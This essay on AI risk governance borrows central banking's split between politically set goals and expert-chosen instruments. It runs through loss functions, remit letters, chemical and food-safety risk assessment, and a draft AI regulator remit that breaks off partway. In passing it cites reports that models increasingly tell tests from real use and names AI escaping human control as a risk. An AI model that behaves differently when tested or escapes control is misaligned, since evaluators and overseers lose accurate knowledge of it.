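# Separating politically set risk tolerance from expert-chosen instruments in AI governance

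## Goal independence and instrument independence

Separating goals from instruments divides public decisions between politicians and experts. Elected authorities state what an institution must achieve, and an expert body (an unelected agency, institute or committee with delegated technical powers) chooses how to achieve it. The most familiar example is central banking, where a government may set an inflation target and leave interest rates to the central bank. Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence have proposed a similar arrangement, in which a public authority would decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable and specialists would work out the tests and precautions that keep risk within that limit.

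The terms *goal independence* and *instrument independence* come from Debelle and Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994). A central bank has goal independence when it is free to set the final objectives of monetary policy, and instrument independence when it is free to choose how to pursue its objectives. A bank with goal independence could decide that stable prices mattered less than stable output, and act on that ranking. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence, because its contract with the government set its inflation goal but it chose its own methods. A bank ordered to make the money stock grow at a given rate would have neither kind, although Debelle and Fischer concede that somebody would still have to make technical decisions about how to hit that rate.

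The US Federal Reserve and Germany's Bundesbank both chose their own instruments, but their goal independence was harder to classify. The Federal Reserve's mandate was so vague that the bank had considerable goal independence in practice. The Bundesbank had to protect the value of the currency and to support the government's economic programme when doing so did not conflict with that duty.

### Why the weight on output is a political choice

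Economists describe a central bank's choices with a loss function, a formula that scores how bad an outcome is. The standard one is

L = (inflation − target)² + λ(output − target)²

Squaring means a miss in either direction counts, and a large miss counts more than proportionately. The weight on output relative to inflation is λ (lambda). At λ = 0 only inflation matters, and at λ = 1 a one-point miss on output is as bad as a one-point miss on inflation. Debelle and Fischer use the same idea, but they call the bank's weight μ and set the inflation target at zero to keep the algebra short.

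Suppose an oil shock has pushed up prices. In this hypothetical case, a sharp rise in interest rates would leave inflation 1 point above target and output 3 points below, while a gentler course would leave inflation 3 points above and output 1 point below. If the loss is the squared inflation miss plus λ times the squared output miss, the losses are 1 + 9λ for the sharp rise and 9 + λ for the gentler course. The sharp rise is therefore better if λ is below 1, and the gentler course is better if λ is above 1. Economists can estimate the four misses, but they cannot derive λ from those estimates because it represents how much a society minds lost output compared with rising prices.

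The usual argument against letting politicians run monetary policy is that they would create too much inflation. Workers agree their wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. A policymaker who cares about output can then raise it by letting prices rise faster than expected, since real wages fall and firms hire more people. But workers foresee this and ask for higher wages at the outset, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no more output. Economists call this problem dynamic inconsistency, because the plan that was best beforehand is no longer best when it is time to carry it out. In Debelle and Fischer's model, average inflation rises with the weight the central bank puts on output and is zero only when that weight is zero.

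One solution is a fixed rule, which needs only a technical office to apply it, not an independent bank. Kenneth Rogoff proposed another in 1985: appoint a "conservative" central banker, one whose λ is lower than society's, and leave the daily decisions to that person. This lowers average inflation, but the banker responds too weakly to output shocks, so output varies more. The best appointee in Rogoff's model therefore still cares somewhat about output. Debelle and Fischer add a government that taxes and spends, and find that the best degree of conservatism rises with society's dislike of inflation and falls with the weight society puts on output. A designer of central banks therefore needs to know society's preferences before calculating how conservative the banker should be.

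Carl Walsh, and separately Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini, later showed that a government could avoid Rogoff's compromise by giving the banker society's own loss function and adding a penalty that grows with inflation. The penalty cancels the temptation to inflate and leaves the response to shocks intact. Debelle and Fischer conclude that a government can remove the inflationary bias without giving up the objective. They also argue that central bankers who answer to nobody elected, and whose contracts reward low inflation, are likely to become too conservative, in effect choosing a λ that is too low.

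In *The Unending Search for Monetary Salvation*, Fischer (1995) concluded that central banks should have instrument independence but not goal independence. He also revised his view of Rogoff's banker, whom he had classed in the 1994 paper as lacking goal independence. He now credited that banker with both kinds, remarking that appointees, like Supreme Court justices, may behave differently once in office. On this later view, a government has less control over the goal when it picks a person with known views than when it writes the goal down. Robert Hall of Stanford, the discussant when the 1994 paper was presented, went further and treated central bankers as technicians. He suggested telling them to hold unemployment at 5.5 percent plus one-sixth of forecast inflation and letting them decide how.

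### What disinflation cost in Germany and the United States

All this assumes that lower or steadier inflation involves a trade-off. Many economists of the early 1990s doubted it, since countries with independent central banks had lower inflation and no visibly worse growth. If there was no trade-off, it would hardly matter who set the goal. Debelle and Fischer tested this on the Bundesbank, the most admired independent central bank of the time. They used the sacrifice ratio, which is the output a country loses while inflation falls, as a percentage of a year's GDP, divided by the fall in inflation in percentage points.

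| Country | Disinflation began | Output lost (% of GDP) | Fall in inflation (points) | Sacrifice ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1969 | 6.29 | 2.14 | 2.94 |
| United States | 1974 | 9.56 | 4.00 | 2.39 |
| United States | 1980 | 16.20 | 8.83 | 1.83 |
| United States | 1989 | 6.05 | 2.03 | 2.98 |
| Germany | 1965 | 6.22 | 2.43 | 2.56 |
| Germany | 1973 | 11.20 | 4.23 | 2.64 |
| Germany | 1981 | 21.20 | 5.95 | 3.56 |

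If people believe a central bank will reduce inflation, it should be able to do so with less economic loss, because wages adjust as soon as it announces its intentions. The Bundesbank's reputation should therefore have given Germany a lower sacrifice ratio, which is the loss per percentage point of inflation reduction. Yet the average ratio is higher for Germany, at about 2.9, than for the United States, at about 2.5. Excluding the two disinflations of the early 1980s reverses the order, with averages of about 2.6 for Germany and 2.8 for the United States. The figures therefore support only the weaker finding that the Bundesbank's reputation did not clearly reduce the loss.

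Debelle and Fischer had two further pieces of evidence. Germany and the United States grew at the same average rate between 1960 and 1992, but Germany had steadier inflation and the United States steadier output, as one would expect if the Germans had put less weight on output (or if different shocks had hit the two countries). Among industrialised countries, those with more independent central banks had lost more output in recessions since 1962, even after allowing for labour-market institutions.

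However, when they looked across countries for a link between central bank independence and the growth or variability of output, they found no trade-off. They fell back on theory and on the German-American comparison, and limited their claim to countries with first-rate central banks. Hall pointed out that the index of independence put the Bundesbank and the Federal Reserve only one point apart, and that the answer seemed to depend on how one measured the volatility of output. The evidence for the trade-off is therefore suggestive but rather weak. The argument for keeping λ political still holds if the trade-off is small, as long as it is real, because somebody then has to choose.

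The case for instrument independence rests on different data. In 17 industrialised countries, inflation was lower where the law gave the central bank a price-stability objective and freedom over its instruments, while rules about appointments made no significant difference. The estimates were imprecise. Debelle reported in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect* (2017) that Ed Balls and co-authors had repeated the exercise with twenty more years of data and found that the link between instrument independence and low inflation held. Debelle, by then deputy governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, thought the distinction between goal and instrument independence had held up well, even if the financial crisis had left central banks with vaguer goals. He also admitted that, for the advanced economies, the case for independence still relied mostly on assertion.

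### The same division for AI

*Frontier AI* means general-purpose models and systems that match or exceed the most advanced in existence. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) take this definition from the British government in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, and note that the frontier moves as models improve. The dangers they consider include cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on a very large scale, and the cutoff varies between laws and papers.

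A *risk tolerance* is the highest likelihood of a stated harm, over a stated period, that the responsible authority will accept. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of at most a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A tolerance written as a limit on likelihood and severity is called a *risk threshold*. American aviation, for example, limits failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one per billion flight hours.

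A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which extra safeguards or a halt become mandatory, such as the ability to guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon. It is easier to check than a risk threshold, but it measures risk only indirectly, because harm also depends on how many people would try to cause it and how well society can defend itself. An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, or of whether its developer can stop it from doing something. A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the chance that a model's abilities lead to harm, such as a filter on dangerous requests or a limit on who may use the model. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, such as existing tools or rival models.

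Put together, and following Koessler and colleagues for most of the order, these make a chain:

1. **Tolerated risk.** An authority states how likely a given harm may be.
2. **Risk estimate.** Analysts build a risk model, a map of the paths from a model's abilities to the harm, and estimate the odds along each path.
3. **Capability threshold.** From the risk model they work out the ability at which risk would pass the limit if nobody added safeguards. They may set the threshold lower still, since dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out.
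4. **Evaluation.** Testers find out whether the model has reached the threshold. This has become harder, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because models more often distinguish a test from real use.
5. **Safeguard.** If the model has reached it, the developer adds measures strong enough to bring residual risk back under the limit.
6. **Release decision.** Somebody decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

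The later part of the chain already operates. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recounts that in April 2026 OpenAI evaluated its GPT-5.5 model, rated it "High" under its own policy, and responded with deployment safeguards and a Trusted Access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview fully completed one of the cyber tests in six of ten attempts, against two for GPT-5.5, but it triggered no protocol under Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold.

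Most AI developers do not state explicitly how much risk they accept. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers usually define acceptable risk through capability thresholds and seldom through the likelihood and severity of harm. A company that does this still implicitly accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, and Campos and colleagues complain that outsiders mostly cannot tell what that level is.

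Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the tolerance through democratically legitimate processes, and Koessler and colleagues likewise consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. Their reason resembles the argument about λ, since setting a threshold requires judgments that are not technical findings. Whoever sets it has to weigh possible harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of precautions should count, and decide whether it is worse to stop a safe model or release a dangerous one. But a regulator is not a legislature, and may itself be an expert body. The Federal Aviation Administration is one, and it set the aviation limit that Campos and colleagues offer as a precedent. That precedent shows a public authority setting the goal for companies, but leaves open whether politicians can set it for experts.

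Campos and colleagues also point out that, for a given risk model, any two of the risk tolerance, the capability threshold and the required strength of safeguards determine the third. An expert body that chose both the threshold and the safeguards would therefore also set the tolerance, whatever the legislature had written. This raises the question of whether a legislature, or the parties to a treaty, can decide how much catastrophic risk to accept while leaving the estimates, thresholds, evaluations, safeguards and release decisions to experts.

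## Sorting AI risk decisions into political and technical ones

A legislature that wants to set a risk tolerance for AI and delegate the rest must first work out which decisions are part of setting the tolerance. A simple test is whether two people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about a decision. If so, the decision is at least partly political, because more research would not settle the disagreement. Otherwise, the legislature loses little by leaving the decision to experts.

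| Decision | Could people who agree on the facts still disagree? | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count? | Yes. One person may want to include lost jobs as well as deaths. | Political |
| How severe must the harm be? | Yes. One may draw the line at 50 deaths and another at 1,000. | Political |
| How likely is too likely? | Yes. People differ in how much danger they will accept for the same benefit. | Political |
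| Over what period? | Yes, about how much later harm matters. Experts can estimate how long a harm takes to develop. | Mixed |
| Whose lives count? | Yes. Some people give foreigners or future generations less weight than fellow citizens. | Political |
| How do benefits weigh against harms? | Yes. Nobody can calculate how many new medicines would justify a given risk of disaster. | Political |
| How much doubt is allowed? | Yes. They may agree on how uncertain an estimate is but not on whether to go ahead. | Mixed |
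| Which evaluations? | Rarely, if they agree on which tests best predict harm. | Mostly technical |
| What pass mark? | Yes, if the test makes mistakes, because a stricter mark also stops more safe models. | Mixed |
| Which safeguards? | Sometimes. Two safeguards may work equally well while one costs users more privacy. | Mostly technical |
| Who may release a model? | Yes, about who should hold that power. Rarely, about whether a model meets conditions already set. | Mixed |

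The political answers can differ widely in other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The activities also differed, so values cannot explain the whole range. The Dutch limit for nuclear accidents shows the role of values more clearly. It allows a yearly probability of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, but only one in a billion for an accident that kills 1,000. The larger accident is 100 times as deadly, and its limit is 10,000 times as strict. A regulator who cared only about expected deaths would have made it 100 times as strict. The extra strictness reflects a dislike of large accidents, which engineers could not have derived from reactor data.

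Regulators also choose whom to protect. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where schools, hospitals or prisons are at risk, and the US nuclear limit on deaths among the wider population covers people within 50 miles of a plant. AI has no such natural boundary, since a cyberattack can hit any country. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that military priorities in US policy have moved the standard of acceptable AI risk towards that of autocracies, which put the regime's welfare before the individual's. It treats such a change as a matter for democratic deliberation.

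Benefits are no easier to settle. Maritime regulators borrowed from aviation a ratio of benefits to deaths, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue may not reflect some of AI's largest benefits, such as advances in basic science.

### Decisions that mix facts and values

Several of the mixed decisions look technical because specialists usually make them. One example is the pass mark on a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Experts can estimate how often each possible mark would stop a safe model and how often it would let a dangerous one through, but those rates do not determine how many safe models are worth stopping to catch one dangerous one. That choice is similar to choosing λ, the weight on output in central banking.

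Even measuring harm involves some choice about what matters. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses an estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, which includes spending on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, which the paper treats as a lower bound. If a legislature allowed AI to raise cyber damage by 1 percent, the allowance would be either $5 billion or $166 million, depending on which figure the experts chose.

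The choice of evaluations can narrow the list of harms as well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that thresholds inevitably centre on what people can measure. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds work poorly for some risks, such as those to fundamental rights, because a model's test results do not reveal them. They also find that companies measure marginal risk against different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. If a rule allows each new model to add one percentage point to the previous model's risk, ten releases can add ten points without any company breaking the rule.

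For catastrophic risk, the most important mixed decision is probably how to treat uncertainty, since there are few past disasters from which to estimate the odds. Industries with longer records have rules for this. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software can specify how much assurance a given level of risk requires, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), but frontier AI has no such standard, so developers must decide for themselves how much is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer 0 percent for its process of setting a tolerance because it found no evidence that the developer had asked the public or regulators what risk was acceptable.

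Philosophers dispute whether scientists can ever keep values out of such judgments, but regulators have had to find procedures for making them. The two best known come from chemical and food regulation.

### The Red Book

By the early 1980s, American decisions about chemicals that might cause cancer, such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, had become bitterly controversial. The evidence was often indirect, and some critics wanted to take the scientific work away from the regulatory agencies. Congress ordered a study, which the National Research Council published as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book.

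The Red Book distinguishes *risk assessment*, which uses evidence to describe how a hazard affects health, from *risk management*, which weighs the possible responses and chooses one in the light of economic, social and political concerns. A full risk assessment has four steps:

1. **Hazard identification.** Does the chemical cause the illness?
2. **Dose-response assessment.** How does the probability of illness change with the dose?
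3. **Exposure assessment.** How much of the chemical do people take in?
4. **Risk characterisation.** How large is the resulting risk, and how uncertain is the estimate?

The committee behind the Red Book found that this division does not cleanly separate facts from politics. It counted 25 points in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment at which assessors had to make a judgment. At many of them, the evidence left two or more *inference options*, meaning defensible ways of drawing a conclusion from incomplete data. One such judgment is whether to count benign tumours as evidence that a chemical causes cancer. Some probably become malignant and others do not, and counting them all often makes the chemical look more dangerous.

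Another is how to extrapolate from the high doses that laboratory animals receive to the low doses that matter in daily life. An earlier Council report had used three mathematical models to estimate how much of a carcinogenic nitrosamine would cause cancer in one rat in a million. Two gave 0.03 and 0.04 parts per billion, and the third gave 2.7. So even if a regulator had fixed the tolerance at one in a million, the choice of model could have changed the permitted dose by a factor of 90, at least for rats.

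The committee called these choices *risk assessment policy*. A scientist may see such a choice as professional judgment, while an official sees it as a decision about how cautious to be. The committee also warned that assessors might pick cautious options for chemicals their agency wanted to regulate and lenient options for the rest.

The Red Book recommended keeping assessment and management distinct in concept without moving them into separate organisations. Separation would make assessors less responsive to the agencies' needs and would not supply the missing data, which the committee considered the basic problem. The committee had compared several agencies and found no clear advantage in any one structure. It proposed that agencies explain in writing why they chose one inference option over another, and that uniform guidelines settle as many of these choices as possible in advance. An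 independent scientific board would draft the guidelines, and the agencies would adopt them but could depart from them when there was unusual evidence about a particular chemical. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reports that it has built the Red Book's principles into its practice ever since.

The Red Book therefore only partly supports the idea of an independent AI agency. It supports the distinction between estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it, but expresses doubt that a separate organisation would improve the estimates.

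### Risk assessment policy in food safety

The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets international food standards under the UN's food and health agencies. Before its experts begin an assessment, risk managers have to make the judgment calls that the Red Book identified. The managers are the Commission and its committees, and the assessors are mainly expert bodies that the two agencies run jointly. Under principles the Commission adopted in 2003, managers should establish the risk assessment policy in advance, after consulting the assessors and other interested parties. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) describes such a policy as guidelines for the value judgments and policy choices that may arise at specific points in an assessment. Assessors must report uncertainties, assumptions and any minority opinions, but managers are responsible for deciding how uncertainty should affect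 the final decision. The Commission's *Working principles for risk analysis for food safety for application by governments* (2020) extends the rule about setting the policy in advance to national authorities.

The Codex committee on food additives and contaminants used this rule for contaminants and natural toxins. Codex Alimentarius Commission documents include a policy on how to estimate how much of them people consume. As FAO describes the process, the committee asks a joint expert committee, JECFA, for an estimate. JECFA combines data on how much of the contaminant each food contains with data on how much of each food people eat, and adds up the total from the whole diet. The Codex committee then takes the result into account when considering what to recommend.

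Somebody has to decide in advance whom a food standard must protect. Suppose rice contains 0.1 milligrams of a contaminant per kilogram, and up to 0.04 milligrams a day is safe. Someone who eats 200 grams of rice a day takes in 0.02 milligrams, which is safe, but someone who eats 600 grams takes in 0.06, which is not. JECFA can calculate both amounts, but they don't determine whether the standard must protect people who eat unusually large amounts of rice. Under the 2003 principles, risk assessment policy defines the situations that assessors should consider, and assessors must consider susceptible and high-risk groups.

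Codex can also set limits on veterinary drugs in food when data are incomplete. These limits are normally based on an acceptable daily intake, the amount a 60-kilogram person could consume every day for life without appreciable risk. The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Codex Committee on Residues of Veterinary Drugs in Foods* explains that they may instead be based on a temporary intake with an additional safety factor. An extra factor of 2, for example, would halve the permitted amount.

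But doubt can also lead to weaker rules. Under the 2003 principles, when there is evidence of a risk but the data are insufficient, the Commission should not proceed with a standard and should consider something like a code of practice instead. An AI regime with the same default would put no binding limit on a model whose dangers nobody understood. A legislature might prefer to require developers to hold such a model back, and expertise in testing models cannot settle which default is better.

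### Three ways to draw the line for AI

A hypothetical AI model makes it easier to see how much a legislature should decide. Experts think its chance of contributing to a catastrophe within a year is most likely one in 100,000, but they cannot rule out one in 1,000.

**Severity only.** A legislature could define how bad a harm must be and leave everything else to others. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the line at a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The argument for legislating only severity is that anyone can understand what 50 deaths means, but nobody can yet reliably estimate how likely a model is to cause them. Koessler and colleagues consider this difficulty the main limitation of risk thresholds, and add that companies know most about their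 models while governments know most about possible attackers. But defining a catastrophe does not set a risk tolerance. Whoever applies the law still decides how likely is too likely, and could approve or reject the hypothetical model whatever the estimate.

A legislature could set a probability and a period as well as a severity, such as one chance in 10,000 per year. Companies would then find it harder to measure a risk first and declare it acceptable afterward. Koessler and colleagues also argue that using the same limit for different dangers would help direct safety spending to where it is most needed, and that developers would remain free to find cheaper safeguards. World Trade Organization rules on food safety similarly separate a country's chosen level of protection from the measures that achieve it. The experts would choose the risk models, evaluations, capability thresholds and safeguards.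 They would also choose how to treat uncertainty, which would determine whether the hypothetical model meets the limit, because its most likely risk estimate is a tenth of the limit and its highest is ten times the limit.

**Severity, probability and rules for doubt.** To settle such cases, a legislature could require the highest credible risk estimate to fall below the limit. It could also specify the baseline for marginal risk and say what happens when data are missing. The hypothetical model would then be held back until there were stronger safeguards or better evidence. Koessler and colleagues favour a wider margin of safety for more serious and less reversible harms. This supports a strict rule for catastrophes, although such a rule also holds back more models that would have been safe. Experts would still decide which estimates were credible, how to test models and which safeguards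 were strong enough.

Without rules for doubt, the experts may end up setting the tolerance. But politicians would need to understand technical choices well enough to write those rules. The Red Book found 38 points of judgment in only two of its four steps, so a legislature could hardly cover them all. It could let scientists draft the rules, as the Red Book proposed, and adopt them before any assessment begins, as Codex managers do. It would do best to focus on the few choices that most affect the result, such as the choice between models that changed the nitrosamine dose by a factor of 90.

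## Writing the political instruction: remit letters and policy targets agreements

A legislature that sets risk tolerance itself has to write it down in a form that an expert body can follow. Central banking has produced two kinds of document for this. In New Zealand's *policy targets agreement*, the finance minister and the governor of the central bank agreed on the inflation target in writing. A *remit* is a published government instruction that states the objective an expert body must pursue. Britain has used remits since 1997, and New Zealand replaced its agreement with one in 2019.

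### New Zealand's agreement

Under a law of 1964, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand had to promote growth, social welfare, trade, full employment and stable prices. A new Act, passed in 1989 with the support of both main parties, gave it a single economic objective. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, quotes this as "achieving and maintaining stability in the general level of prices". The Act did not define stability as a number, so the minister and the governor had to agree on one. Together, the Act and the first agreements had four main parts:

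1. **Target.** Price stability meant consumer price inflation of 0 to 2 percent a year.
2. **Exceptions.** The Bank could miss the target after certain events, such as a jump in world prices, a change in sales taxes or government charges, a natural disaster, or a disease that killed much of the country's livestock.
3. **Publication.** The minister and the governor could change the target if both agreed, but they had to do so in writing and in public.
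4. **Responsibility.** The governor alone was responsible for meeting the target, and could lose the job for missing it.

The exceptions settled part of the trade-off between inflation and output in advance. Suppose inflation was 1.5 percent and a higher sales tax lifted it to 3 percent. Without an exception, the governor would have had to raise interest rates and accept lower output to bring inflation back below 2 percent. The exception allowed the governor to wait for the effect of the tax to pass instead.

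Later ministers and governors widened the target band to 0–3 percent in 1996, raised its floor to 1 percent in 2002, and added a focus on the 2 percent midpoint in 2012. In 2018 they added support for employment.

### The agreement as a contract

Walsh described the agreement as an employment contract between the government and the governor, with inflation as the measure of the governor's performance. His theory shows why such a contract could work even though it mentions only inflation. Suppose the inflation target is zero, but policymakers would like output to be k points above its normal level. Because only unexpected inflation raises output, the loss function is

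L = π² + λ(π − πᵉ − k)²

where π is actual inflation and πᵉ is the inflation workers expected when they agreed their wages. A policymaker who takes those expectations as given will raise inflation until the harm from a little more equals the benefit. Workers foresee this, so πᵉ equals π, and inflation settles at λk. If λ is 0.5 and k is 4, the country gets 2 percent inflation and no extra output.

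Now suppose the contract adds a penalty of 2λk, or 4 in this example, for each point of inflation. The penalty exactly cancels the benefit of surprising workers, so inflation settles at zero. The penalty per point is the same whether inflation is high or low, so the banker still responds to shocks as society would want.

But the result depends on the banker having the same λ as society. If the banker cares only about inflation, a simple penalty will not produce the right response to shocks, and the contract must be more complicated. Walsh concluded that a price-stability mandate should adjust a central bank's objectives without becoming the only one.

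Walsh also explained why the bank should not write its own contract. Just as society gains by appointing Rogoff's conservative banker, that banker would gain by handing policy to someone even more conservative. He found that a bank free to choose its own performance measure would put no weight on unemployment, however much the public cared about it.

A government that is tempted to inflate might also be tempted to abandon the contract. Walsh argued that institutions are harder to change than policies, and that even a duty to announce changes publicly makes them politically difficult. The duty to publish is therefore much of what holds the government to the contract. When Walsh wrote, however, New Zealand's reforms were only five years old, and he considered their effectiveness untested.

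### New Zealand's remit

In 2019 New Zealand transferred responsibility for monetary policy from the governor to a committee and replaced the policy targets agreement with a remit. The minister now issues the remit, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, but still has to agree with the committee on a charter, which covers the committee's procedures and what it must publish.

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2026) gives the current objective as annual inflation of "between 1 and 3 percent over the medium term", and the committee must pay particular attention to the midpoint of 2 percent. The phrase "medium term" gives the committee some freedom over how quickly to correct a miss.

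Two changes in 2023 show how little protection a scheduled review gives. Inside Government's *RBNZ Monetary Policy Committee remit and charter renewed* reports that the finance minister, Grant Robertson, completed the remit's first five-year review in June and made only minimal changes. O'Leary's *NZ Gov. Rejigs RBNZ's MPC Remit, Charter* reports that one of these replaced "keep" with "achieve and maintain" in the inflation objective. In December a new minister, Nicola Willis, removed the employment objective after consulting the central bank. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Monetary Policy Remit amended* (2023) confirms that the inflation target stayed the same.

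Officials had advised Willis that she could give price stability clearer priority either by amending the Act or by issuing a new remit. The government did both, so a later minister who wants to restore the employment objective will probably need Parliament to amend the Act again. But in the New Zealand Treasury's *Options for the Removing the "Dual Mandate"* (2026), written in 2023, the officials also said they expected labour market conditions to remain relevant to interest rates with or without an employment objective. Removing the objective may therefore have changed the Bank's legal duties more than its decisions.

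### The British remit letter

The Bank of England Act 1998 requires the Bank's monetary policy to maintain price stability and, "subject to that", support the government's economic policy, including its objectives for growth and employment. The Act does not define price stability or the government's policy. The Treasury must define both at least once every 12 months, as HM Treasury's *Monetary policy remit* (2025) explains, and the chancellor does this in a letter to the governor.

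The inflation target and the price index it uses have both changed without altering this structure. *The MPC's remit and trade-off management* (Harrison and Waldron, 2026) traces the target back to October 1992, when the government still set interest rates and aimed for inflation of 1 to 4 percent. The target moved to 2.5 percent in June 1995 and stayed there after the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee began setting interest rates in 1997. In 2004 it became 2 percent on the Consumer Prices Index.

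Chancellor John Healey confirmed the 2 percent inflation target again in October 2026, according to ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England's 2% inflation target* (2026). The target applies at all times and is symmetric, so inflation of 1 percent is as much of a miss as inflation of 3 percent. The governor must write an open letter of explanation if inflation is more than one percentage point from the target. This does not turn the target into a range, and inflation of 2.9 percent is still too high even though it requires no letter.

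The letter sets no deadline for returning to the target. In *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee*, Chancellor Rachel Reeves (2024) warned that holding inflation at target after a shock "may cause undesirable volatility in output", so the committee may let inflation deviate temporarily. A clause dating from 2013 adds that unusually large or persistent shocks may force a harder choice between returning to target quickly and protecting output. The committee must explain publicly how long it intends to take and how it has weighed inflation against output. If the miss is large enough to require an open letter, the chancellor says in reply whether the balance is right.

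Harrison and Waldron, who work at the Bank, call the remit an "incomplete contract". They infer from its warning about output that λ should generally be above zero, but find that the remit does not specify a value. They also argue that the best value can depend on the shock. When higher oil prices directly raise petrol prices, the committee may be right to tolerate the inflation, because higher interest rates would mostly take effect after the increase had passed. If workers and firms begin to expect lasting inflation, the committee may need a lower λ and a stronger response.

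New Zealand's early agreements let politicians decide more of the trade-off than the British remit does, because they listed in advance the shocks that would excuse missing the inflation target. Under the British remit, the committee decides how quickly to bring inflation back to target and then defends its choice. This approach copes better with shocks that nobody foresaw, but it gives experts some control over a preference that only society can supply.

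### Who writes the instruction, and for how long

Canada combines features of both systems. Its government and central bank agree on an inflation target for five years at a time, and in November 2026 they renewed the 2 percent target (Lord, 2026, *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal*).

| | New Zealand agreement | New Zealand remit | British remit | Canadian agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
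| Who sets the target | Minister and governor | Minister | Chancellor | Government and central bank |
| Who must meet it | Governor | Committee | Committee | Central bank |
| Normal renewal | With each governor's term | Five-year review | Every year | Every five years |
| Target | 0–2%, later 1–3% | 1–3%, focus on 2% | 2% | 2%, within 1–3% |

Negotiation lets a central bank reject a target it could not meet, and makes it harder for the bank to blame the government later. But it gives an unelected official a say over the goal. An imposed remit makes political responsibility clearer, although ministers may set an unrealistic target if they do not listen to experts.

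An agreement with one governor makes that person clearly responsible for meeting the target. It also ties the target to a personal appointment, so a government can look for a candidate who will accept the terms it wants. A committee's remit can outlast any governor, but it spreads responsibility among several people. Ministers can still influence how a committee interprets its remit by choosing its members. The Bank of England told MPs in December 2026 that British ministers have somewhat more discretion over these appointments than is usual in major advanced economies, according to ABC Money's *Bank of England tells MPs independence should stay but machinery can improve* (2026).

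Political agreement about the goal seems to matter more for a target's stability than how often the remit is renewed, though two countries are limited evidence. Britain renews its remit every year, which should give politicians the most control and the target the least stability. The Bank told MPs that this is unusual, since other countries review their remits perhaps every five years. Yet Britain has kept its 2 percent target since 2004 through several changes of government, while New Zealand changed its objectives repeatedly under arrangements that were supposed to last longer. In her letter, Reeves recognised "a value in continuity" but reserved the right to change the remit on its merits.

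### Crowded remits

Ministers can also easily add aims to a letter they rewrite every year. The 2024 British remit described an economic strategy that included the transition to net zero emissions, industrial policy, access to good jobs and the international competitiveness of financial services. The Monetary Policy Committee must support the government's economic policy as long as this does not compromise price stability, but its main tool is a single interest rate. In *Getting the right directions*, a speech he gave as a committee member, Alan Taylor recalled the economist Jan Tinbergen's rule that policymakers need at least as many instruments as targets.

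*Making an independent Bank of England work better*, a 2023 report by the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee, concluded that the Bank's remit had become too broad, which risked distracting it from price and financial stability. The report recommended narrowing the remit.

Ministers have continued to give the Bank secondary aims. In October 2026 Healey wrote to the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which is responsible for financial stability. HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) includes requests to support the government's competitiveness strategy and to "target improving access to home ownership without prejudicing financial stability". Improving access to home ownership can conflict with financial stability, because letting people borrow more relative to their income helps some of them buy homes but can leave them less able to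 repay. According to Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026), Healey kept financial stability as the committee's primary objective and asked it to manage such conflicts openly.

Ranking the aims in a remit limits the damage done by adding more of them. In March 2026 a Treasury minister told Parliament that the government had no plans to change the Monetary Policy Committee's remit, and that growth remained secondary to price stability (Livermore 2026, in *Bank of England*). But a long list of secondary aims still makes an expert body harder to hold to account, since it can justify almost any decision by pointing to one of them. Fischer made a similar argument for giving central banks only an inflation target. It is less clear that the added aims have made inflation worse. British inflation was well above target for much of the five years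 to 2026, but there were also large energy shocks in that period.

### An illustrative remit for AI

The following remit, including its risk tolerance, is an example rather than a recommendation. Daggers mark clauses with no counterpart in monetary policy.

> **ILLUSTRATION: REMIT FOR THE AI SAFETY REGULATOR**
>
> 1. **Harm.** The regulator must limit the risk that AI contributes to an event killing more than 1,000 people, in any country.
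> 2. **Contribution.†** AI contributes to such an event if, without AI, the event would not have happened or would have killed 1,000 people or fewer.
> 3. **Probability.†** The chance of such an event must be at most 1 in 10,000. This limit covers all AI systems together.
> 4. **Period.** The limit applies separately to each year. A lower risk in one year does not permit a higher risk in another.
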